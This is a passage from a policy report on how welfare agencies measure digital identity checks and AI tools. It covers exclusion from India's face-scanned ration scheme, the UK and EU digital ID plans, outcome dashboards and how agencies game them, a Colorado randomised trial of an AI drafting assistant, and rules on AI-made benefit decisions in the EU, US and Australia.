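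Critics have also attacked how officials calculated the savings on cooking gas. The government said that paying the subsidy into people's bank accounts had removed millions of false gas connections. The subsidy cost ₹233 billion less between April and December 2015 than in the same months of 2014. India's state auditor, CAG (2016), found that ₹216 billion of the fall came from cheaper oil, which reduced the subsidy on each cylinder. Only ₹17.6 billion, or 7.6 percent, came from people buying fewer subsidised cylinders, and some of those people had given up the subsidy voluntarily in response to a public campaign.

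Auditors had less information about the other large schemes. The government had published its method only for the gas scheme, according to a fact-check by The Wire. Responses to Drèze's information requests showed that fake and duplicate cards made up less than 13 percent of the 9.4 million rural work scheme cards deleted in 2016–17.

The government answers the charge of exclusion by pointing to enormous growth in coverage. The Press Information Bureau's *India’s DBT* (2025) summarises a BlueKraft Digital Foundation study that found the number of beneficiaries rose from 110 million to 1.76 billion while subsidies fell from 16 to 9 percent of public spending. Since 1.76 billion is more than India's population, the figure must count many people several times, once for each scheme. Some of the growth may also come from older schemes moving to the new payment system. Direct payment did reach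 a great many people, but the figure doesn't show how many of them had no benefit before.

The study combines its results in a Welfare Efficiency Index, which rose from 0.32 in 2014 to 0.91 in 2023. The index gives 50 percent of its weight to savings, 30 percent to lower subsidy spending and 20 percent to growth in beneficiaries. When an agency removes an entitled person from a scheme, the first two components improve and only the last gets worse, so a country could score well by feeding fewer people.

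### Face scans for mothers and children

India has recently extended identity checks to the take-home rations that pregnant women, nursing mothers and small children get from village centres called anganwadis. Staff use a government app, Poshan Tracker, to compare the woman's face with her Aadhaar photograph when she registers and with a stored image when she collects food. The ministry for women and children piloted face matching in August 2024 and made it compulsory for these rations on 1 July 2025.

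The aim is to stop staff or others from drawing rations for people who do not exist. The app also replaced 11 paper registers that workers had to keep, and it lets a woman who can't come to the centre nominate someone to collect for her.

In BOOM's *When a face scan decides who eats and who keeps their job*, a centre worker asks a woman to blink, keep her face straight and perhaps pull her scarf over her head, as she wore it in the stored photograph. Pregnancy and illness can also change people's faces, and some Aadhaar photographs are years old. According to BOOM's *AI facial recognition is denying food to pregnant women across India*, the ministry has not disclosed whether anyone tested the system's accuracy on pregnant women before its launch. The ministry has also published no count of the fraudulent claims the system has stopped. A count would be particularly useful because the official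 savings table credited earlier reforms with removing 9.88 million false beneficiaries from anganwadi services by March 2025, before face scans became compulsory.

The share of beneficiaries who had completed registration and face matching rose from 76.9 percent in August 2025, according to I-CONnect's *Automating Exclusion*, to 97.87 percent in June 2026. In December 2025, 91.38 percent had completed their registration, but only 52.68 percent had received their ration through this system, according to ministry figures in Deccan Herald's *2.79 crore Anganwadi kids avail benefits of take home ration scheme*.

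1619 Education's *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* attributes the gap to authentication failures, which it says kept nearly half of eligible people from their rations. The ministry's figures are not enough to establish this, because some centres may have run out of supplies and some workers may have handed out food without recording it in the app. But the gap is wide enough that the ministry should be able to explain it, and it does not show up at all in the registration rate.

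The rate rose by more than six points to 97.87 percent between December and June, while the number of verified people fell by more than two million. The ministry counted 45.1 million people who had completed registration in December. The equivalent number in June was about 42.8 million, out of 43.7 million on the list. There may be an innocent reason, since children grow too old for the scheme and the two counts may cover different groups. The December figures also don't quite add up, because 45.1 million is 95 percent of the total given, not 91. Still, the figures would show the same pattern if centres were removing people who failed the check.

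An investigation published by 1619 Education reports that an anganwadi worker, Shyamla Devi, was told to take at least four children off her list because the app repeatedly failed to recognise their mothers. She still feeds them from what little she has. Her kindness serves as an unofficial fallback, so the official records don't show the app's failure or the meals she provides.

Two members of parliament asked the ministry how many people had received their food late or not at all because of the technology. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that the ministry answered with the 97.87 percent rate. By the ministry's own figures, 932,322 eligible people remained unmatched in June 2026. The rate was 99.94 percent in Karnataka but 90.91 percent in Kerala and 74.99 percent in Arunachal Pradesh, a mountainous state in the far north-east. The ministry pointed to a helpline and to an offline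 version of the face check for places without a connection, but neither shows whether the 932,322 people received their food.

### Can people in India refuse?

Enrolling in Aadhaar is voluntary, but the law lets the government require it for subsidies and benefits, a power India's Supreme Court upheld in 2018. People who need subsidised food therefore have little choice. From 1 October 2026, households must also authenticate biometrically to get a refill of subsidised cooking gas, as Burt (2026) reports in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*.

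A good fallback matters more to people who are shut out than a formal right to refuse. *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (The Indian Awaaz, 2026) describes a notification that requires Aadhaar for a children's scholarship under the PM CARES programme. No child may lose the scholarship because authentication failed or because they have no Aadhaar number, and officials must accept other documents in those cases. The government would have to check whether local offices follow this rule.

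A second biometric is a less reliable fallback. In one district of Punjab, all 471 ration depots received iris scanners to help older people and labourers whose fingerprints no longer scan. But people who have had a lens fitted in an eye since enrolling can't get their ration until they update their record, according to a June 2026 report in the newspaper Punjabi Jagran. Many of the people with worn fingertips are old enough to need this surgery.

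The checks also don't stop all fraud. An audit in the state of Odisha found 2,487 cases in which dead construction workers had apparently kept receiving Aadhaar-linked rations (The New Indian Express' *2.4K ‘dead’ workers use Aadhaar to get PDS benefits in Odisha* (2026)). Biometric checks work best against strangers who impersonate someone else, and do much less about out-of-date lists or dealers who cheat the people they serve.

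Linking more databases could spread mistakes from one to another. *Congress terms voter ID rule for welfare scheme benefits access ‘rights chori’* (Nair, 2026) reports that a minister said in the autumn of 2026 that some welfare payments would require a voter ID number, and that the opposition condemned the plan. A recent revision of the electoral rolls had removed about 130 million names. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) argues that people who lost their vote could also lose their benefits. Many of the deletions may have been correct, since people die and move, but under such a rule an election official's error could deprive a family of its income.

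### Britain's plan and its abandonment

The British government launched GOV.UK Verify, a login service, in 2016 and expected it to have 25 million users by 2020. By February 2019 it had 3.6 million, according to the National Audit Office, which examines public spending. Only 48 percent of people who tried to verify their identity succeeded, against a forecast of 90 percent. That figure left out people who gave up before finishing the application, so the true share was lower.

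In September 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a national digital ID that would be stored on people's phones. It was to be free for citizens and legal residents, and people would need it to prove their right to work. He argued mainly that it would curb illegal employment, but also promised easier access to public services. Nearly 3 million people signed a petition against it, many of them worried about surveillance. In January 2026 the government dropped the requirement and said workers could prove their status digitally in other ways.

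Officials were still building the scheme in June, when the Cabinet Office's *Business and civil society leaders brought together* (2026) announced outside advisers to help make it work for the public. The government then declined to publish the advisory group's minutes (The News International's *UK confirms digital ID watchdog will operate in ‘secret’, sparking backlash* (2026)). Andy Burnham's spokesperson said on 18 July, two days before Burnham succeeded Starmer, that Burnham would drop the scheme and spend the money on needs such as the cost of living. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) gives the projected cost as £1.8 billion over three years.

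The risk of exclusion didn't end with the national scheme, because employers must still check every worker's right to work (New Vision, *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme*, 2026). Private companies with government certification carry out many identity checks, and in September 2026 lawmakers were still debating how a government wallet should work (Burt, *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans*, 2026). An employer with two suitable applicants may prefer the one whose status takes a minute to confirm online. The other applicant, who has no passport and keeps failing the online check, may lose the job without any official record of the failure. A private company's success rate will be no more informative about this than Verify's was.

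### The European wallet

The European Union has chosen a voluntary system with strong legal guarantees. Under a 2024 regulation, each member state must offer residents a digital identity wallet, a phone app that can hold an identity card, driving licence, disability certificate and educational records. Agencies can confirm that a document from the wallet is genuine without asking for a paper copy. Users can share only what a service needs, such as proof that they are over 18 rather than their date of birth.

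The wallet could remove a good deal of administrative burden for people who can use it. Suppose a disabled person applies for four kinds of help in a year, and each application takes an hour of finding, copying and posting documents. If the wallet cuts each hour to five minutes, the person saves 3 hours and 40 minutes a year. The agencies also save time, and forged certificates become much harder to use.

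The deadline for offering the wallet is 24 December 2026, and most countries will miss it. Only three had delivered by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In early December, a Latvian official said practically no country would be ready and the European Commission was still working on certification requirements. He expected the wallet to arrive in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

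The regulation forbids public and private services from disadvantaging people who don't use the wallet, and it requires other means of identification to remain available. This is better protection than Indian ration holders have. But it will be hard to enforce if an agency formally keeps the alternative open while closing counters or letting its paper queue grow, so that wallet users get an answer in a day and everyone else waits a month.

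The Union has since changed its target for 2030, which makes such pressure less likely. In 2021 the European Commission proposed that 80 percent of citizens should use a digital identity by then. A government could have reached 80 percent by making paper applications slower. The programme that the Union adopted in 2022 instead calls for all citizens to have access to a secure electronic identity that other member states recognise. Access is a fairer goal than use, because it leaves people free to decline. But a government could report 100 percent access once everyone has the right to an app, even if some people's phones are too old to run it.

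Member states will have to collect statistics on the number of people with a valid wallet, the services that accept it, complaints, and incidents that prevent people from using it. The regulation does not require them to count people who try to set up a wallet and fail. Someone who gives up after three rejected face scans and goes to a government office instead will appear in these statistics only if they complain.

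## Measuring what happened to the citizen's case

An agency that logs every attempt to set up a digital wallet, including failed ones, can count the people who give up after three rejected face scans. It can similarly measure most of what citizens need from government by following each case to its end. Six outcome measures cover most of these needs.

| Measure | Formula | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
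| Correct payment on audit | cases where reviewers confirm the amount (zero for a refusal) ÷ cases they review | A random sample of approvals and refusals, and independent reviewers |
| Time to a correct decision | date of the correct decision − date of the first request | Case dates, including appeals, for the audited sample |
| First-contact resolution | people who need no further contact on the same matter ÷ people who get in touch | Calls, chats and web visits, linked to cases |
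| Take-up | entitled people who receive the benefit ÷ entitled people | Payment records, and an estimate of who is entitled |
| Appeals overturned | appeals that change the decision ÷ appeals decided | Results of tribunals and internal reviews |
| People lost at each step | 1 − (people who reach the next step ÷ people who reach this one) | A log of every attempt, including unfinished ones |

### How agencies could game them

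Goodhart's law applies to these measures too. If an audit covers only payments, it misses wrongful refusals, and an agency can improve its result by refusing every doubtful claim. Reviewers may also miss a wrongful refusal if they check only whether the file supports the decision. If software loses a payslip and an official refuses the claim because the payslip is missing, the file supports the refusal. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 officials handled nearly half of refusals of American food assistance improperly or without adequate notice. That figure includes faulty procedure, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of the people refused were entitled to help. An audit should report wrong results and faulty procedure separately.

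Indiana's contractors met their deadlines by refusing people. This would not have worked if the deadlines had applied to the time until each person had the right decision. A claim that an agency wrongly refuses on day 5 and a tribunal corrects on day 95 would then count as 95 days. Managers could still start counting late, for instance only when they consider a claim complete. They could also neglect old cases, because an average of closed cases leaves out those still open, so the agency should also publish the age of its open cases.

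First-contact resolution counts people who give up as resolved cases, because they make no further contact. An agency could therefore raise its rate by shortening its telephone hours. A safer measure would count a matter as resolved only if the case also moved forward, for example because a missing document arrived.

Take-up depends on an estimate of how many people are entitled, so an agency can raise it by choosing a low estimate. It can also raise take-up by concentrating on people who are easy to reach and are owed little. If nine people are owed £100 each and a tenth person is owed £5,000, paying only the nine gives a take-up of 90 percent by headcount but 15 percent by money, so both figures are worth publishing.

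A falling appeal rate may mean better decisions or discouraged claimants. The share of appeals that succeed is also unclear on its own, because it rises both when decisions get worse and when only people with very strong cases appeal. An agency can lower this share by conceding strong cases before the hearing, which is good for those appellants but keeps the fault out of the tribunal's figures while it still harms other people. An audit helps show what share of wrong refusals are corrected on appeal. If the audit suggests that 200 refusals were wrong, and 20 of them were overturned on appeal, the appeals system corrected one wrong refusal in ten.

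The number of people lost at each step depends on where the agency starts counting. It can report fewer losses by counting only people who get past the login screen, or move losses to a later step by accepting incomplete claims and refusing them afterwards. Some people leave because they have correctly worked out that they don't qualify, so the agency needs to phone a sample of those who left and ask why.

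Cheating on one of these measures often shows up in another. Hasty refusals, for example, shorten decision times but look bad in an audit. The audit is the weak point because several of the other figures rely on it, so the reviewers should not report to the managers whose decisions they check.

### One service, two dashboards

Suppose a county pays a heating grant of £600 a year, and 10,000 residents are entitled to it. The county replaces its paper form and phone line with an AI agent that explains the grant, collects documents and decides simple claims. After a year, the usage figures look excellent.

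| Usage dashboard | Before | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calls or conversations | 14,000 | 31,000 |
| Users satisfied at the end | 74% | 82% |
| Contacts handled without staff | 20% | 75% |
| Average time to first decision | 21 days | 6 days |
| Appeals | 200 | 100 |

The outcome dashboard covers the same service in the same two years.

| Outcome dashboard | Before | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
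| Entitled people who start a claim | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Entitled people who finish it | 7,200 | 7,000 |
| Entitled people refused by mistake | 360 | 700 |
| Mistaken refusals corrected on appeal | 100 (28%) | 60 (9%) |
| Entitled people paid in the end | 6,940 | 6,360 |
| Take-up | 69% | 64% |
| Correct payment on audit, all claims | 95% | 91% |

(The last row includes people who claim without being entitled. There are 800 of them before the change and 1,000 after it, and 40 and 50 of them respectively get the grant by mistake.)

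Appeals halved while mistaken refusals nearly doubled, so the fall in appeals was bad news. The county also pays 570 fewer grants and spends £342,000 less on them, which it could easily present in its budget report as a saving from automation.

Scrapping the agent would be a mistake, though. It led 1,000 more entitled people to start a claim, and those who get the right answer now get it much sooner. But 2,000 entitled people now drop out before finishing, compared with 800 before. If the county kept the higher number of starts and restored the old rates of completion and accuracy, it would pay about 7,700 entitled people, more than it ever has. The usage dashboard doesn't show the dropouts, because someone who abandons a claim after five conversations still adds five to the first row.

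### Cost, delay and privacy

Outcome data are expensive to collect. If the county's reviewers check 400 cases a year at three hours each, and their time costs £40 an hour, the audit costs £48,000, as much as 80 grants. The county then knows its accuracy to within about two percentage points either way. A national agency making eight million decisions a year would need to check about the same number of cases for the same precision, so the cost per decision would be negligible. The objection to the cost is therefore strongest for small local programmes, which could share a team of reviewers.

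Audits are also too slow to guide staff from week to week. Spread over a year, 400 reviews come to about eight a week. If accuracy falls from 95 to 91 percent, reviewers find roughly one extra error every three weeks, which is too few to distinguish from chance. Managers need faster signals, such as failed submissions, unfinished claims and repeat contacts about the same case. These are also proxies, so managers can use the audit each year to check whether they still rise and fall with the errors that matter.

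The privacy objection is harder to answer, because an agency can't measure take-up without knowing the incomes and households of people who never claimed. Robodebt was built on a link between tax and benefit records, and HMRC suspended child benefit because of travel data, so people have reason to fear that officials will use records linked for measuring unpaid benefits to look for debts. A statistics office could link the records for a sample, remove the names and give the agency only totals, but then the agency couldn't write to the people who are missing out.

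British councils seem far from facing these dilemmas. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 practitioners, policymakers and specialists in mid-2025 about AI in public services. The interviewees said that councils rarely discuss error rates, rework, backlogs or timeliness when they talk about AI, and the researchers found little attention to complaints and appeals. Councils usually express the gains as hours saved, and some buy tools because they fear falling behind.

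One interviewee described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary described something completely different. If she hadn't read it through, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan. The summary would still have counted as a success if the only measure were hours saved. The study interviewed seventeen people, recruited partly through professional networks, so it can't show how common this is, and much of it concerns services for children with special educational needs. But it suggests that some councils couldn't tell whether their AI tools had made decisions better or worse.

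### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best example of testing an AI tool before adopting it comes from unemployment benefits. When workers and employers give different accounts of why a job ended, an official called an adjudicator sends follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that a Stanford-based group built with Colorado's labour department to suggest topics and draft the questions. The state wanted all the data to stay on its own systems, which ruled out the most powerful commercial models, so the group trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on 46,000 examples from past cases.

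Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. The researchers randomly assigned each adjudicator to start with or without the tool, then switched them every week. They gave each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and collected 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them.

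An agency could have judged the tool in any of three ways, with very different results.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask the adjudicators | All eight found it useful and would use it at least sometimes |
| Compare the model's own drafts with the questions sent at the time | Reviewers preferred the model's in 54% of comparisons and the old ones in 31% |
| Compare adjudicators with and without the tool | No clear difference in quality, and an average saving of 4 seconds per draft |

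Even if the tool had no effect on speed, a gap of 4 seconds or more would appear by chance in about four out of five trials. The tool did make the questionnaires longer, from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3, which is slightly more work for the people answering them.

The comparison with old questionnaires is misleading because the work of adjudicators without AI also beat the old questionnaires, by 56 percent to 26. These adjudicators may have been better than average, or taken more care because they were in a trial and had no backlog. An agency without a control group would have credited the AI with an improvement that had other causes. Most agencies report new technology this way, by comparing this year's figures with last year's.

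Magesh and colleagues see some promise in the tool for weaker staff. Two adjudicators said it often helped them find topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. This is weak evidence for a general claim, because the group contained only two people and the researchers formed it from the adjudicators' own answers. A repeat of the trial today might also change the null result, because Llama 3 dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable.

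The trial also didn't measure outcomes. Nobody sent the questions to real claimants, so the researchers couldn't observe whether better questions lead to more accurate decisions, fewer rounds of correspondence or fewer appeals, which they list as subjects for future work. Although the trial was careful and had a control group, it used the reviewers' opinion of a draft as a proxy because the real outcomes would have taken months to appear.

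### Evaluation before adoption

Ho and colleagues, who include several members of the Colorado team, argue that American law already requires this kind of testing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the procedure a person is due depends on what they stand to lose, the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it from them and how much added safeguards would help, and the government's interest. Nobody can weigh that risk without knowing how often the procedure goes wrong. They conclude that an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it is likely to violate due process, and probably procurement law.

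This is a proposal in a law journal, and courts have not adopted it as a general rule. The article suggests that lawsuits, legislation, agency guidance or contract terms could put the proposal into effect. Contracts look the most practical, because an agency can ask for a trial before it pays.

One agency's AI system supposedly "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog in a month. A cleared backlog is good for claimants only if the decisions are right. Supporters of rapid adoption can answer that delay hurts people too. During the pandemic, the share of American unemployment payments that arrived on time fell from 90 to 52 percent, and a tool with a few flaws might have been much better than waiting. This is a good argument for comparing an AI system with the service people actually get, mistakes included, rather than with a perfect one, but it is a weaker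 argument against testing, since an agency can introduce a tool in some offices first and use the others as a control group.

Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models, would be a cheaper alternative if they resembled the work of a public agency. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,304 papers, looking for tests that follow a process through connected steps, use realistic tasks like those public bodies perform, and report both cost and fairness between groups. None of the papers met all these conditions. About 78 percent reported neither cost nor fairness, and only 1.9 percent reported fairness.

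Only eight of the benchmarks tested a multi-step process specific to the public sector, and these covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security. The researchers checked a language model against their own labels for 54 papers, then used it for most of the sorting. The model applied a stricter definition of public-sector work than they did, so the true number may be somewhat higher than eight. Even so, an agency that buys an AI agent for benefit claims will have to write its own test, based on its own past cases.

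### Telling people what they are owed

AI can serve citizens' interests most directly by finding people who are missing out on benefits. South Korea's benefit notification service uses personal data to tell people about support they may qualify for. 최 reported in September 2026 that the service had passed 4.15 million users. The government plans to tailor the notices to events such as a job search, a birth or a house move, and to add automatic applications and a voice service.

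The headline figure is the number of users, which doesn't show how much money reaches them. If 10 percent of the 4.15 million users are missing a benefit, 20 percent of those claim it because of a notice, and 90 percent of the claims succeed, about 75,000 people would gain something. If only 2 percent claimed because of a notice, about 7,500 would. The ministry could find out which estimate is closer by matching notices to later payments, preferably with a comparison group.

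Trials of outreach elsewhere have done this, and their results vary widely. The economists Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Within nine months, 6 percent of those sent no message had enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those sent a letter about the benefit and 18 percent of those also offered help applying. The people who enrolled because of the outreach were less poor and less ill than those who enrolled without it, so take-up can rise without reaching the people in greatest need.

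Saurabh Bhargava, Dayanand Manoli and the IRS wrote to 35,000 Californians who had filed a tax return but not claimed a tax credit for low earners. A simpler letter raised the response rate from 14 to 23 percent. When Elizabeth Linos and colleagues later promoted the same credit in six experiments with about a million Californians, their messages had no detectable effect on whether people filed a return or claimed the credit.

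The most likely explanation is the amount of work people had left to do. Those in the IRS experiment had already filed and only had to return a short form, while many in the later experiments would have had to prepare a whole tax return. If that is right, Korea's planned automatic applications should do more good than its notices. They also carry a new risk. If the records are outdated, people may receive money they never asked for and later have to repay it.

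Korea will presumably introduce automatic applications in stages anyway, so it could run its own trial at little cost. If it chose the order of the districts at random, as Jharkhand did with its fingerprint checks, it could measure how much extra money the service brought people.

### Reasons, human review and appeal

Some protections should not depend on how well a service scores. Even if 99 percent of decisions are correct, a person who gets a wrong one needs to know the reason for it and have someone who can change it. A vague reason makes a decision harder to challenge. In *Scenario 4*, an illustrative case on an Australian government website, someone asks a chatbot why they have to provide a document, and it gives a vague answer instead of citing the policy or law that requires it. If the chatbot had cited the rule, the person could have checked it or taken it to an adviser.

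The European Union's AI Act treats systems that decide who gets essential public benefits, or that reduce or reclaim them, as high-risk. Public bodies that use these systems will have to assess the effect on people's rights, assign trained staff to oversee the system, and tell people that they are subject to it. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the European Union adopted a regulation postponing them to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. The duties were delayed partly because of a lack of technical standards, only one of which had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

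The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision about them. This right is outside the chapter that the Union postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical value before December 2027 is doubtful, because the rules that define a high-risk system have not yet taken effect. Chatbots must already make clear that people are dealing with a machine, and data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions with legal effects since 2018. Each country's own law still governs appeals against benefit decisions.

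An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. They must also give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency that has not adopted these practices must stop using the system unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver, though small pilots are exempt. An agency may cite costs or customer experience as well as outcomes when it assesses a system's expected benefit, so a good satisfaction score could help justify a system that decides claims.

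Compliance with the 3 April 2026 deadline was uneven. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, some agencies had met the requirements, and others had reclassified systems as not high-impact, which removed the obligation. Two of the State Department's high-impact systems had no information about an appeal process. Some agencies, including the health department, which runs Medicare, had published no update.

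The memorandum doesn't bind the state agencies that decide claims for unemployment benefits and food assistance. Their claimants rely on older law, including *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. That right is of little use to people who don't know an agency has accused them, as happened under Michigan's MiDAS system.

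Australia has been slow to regulate automated decisions, given the scale of Robodebt. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for them, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations and published business rules that outside experts could examine. The government began consulting on one in November 2024. A narrower requirement is due to start on 10 December 2026, when agencies and companies will have to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they leave wholly or largely to computer programs. That will help journalists and advocacy groups more than claimants, few of whom read a privacy policy before they receive a letter about a debt.

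A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old appeals tribunal in October 2024, and it must publish decisions that settle significant points of law or have significant implications for government policy. If the old tribunal had published its March 2017 decision against income averaging, other people with averaged debts could have cited it more than two years before the government stopped using the method.
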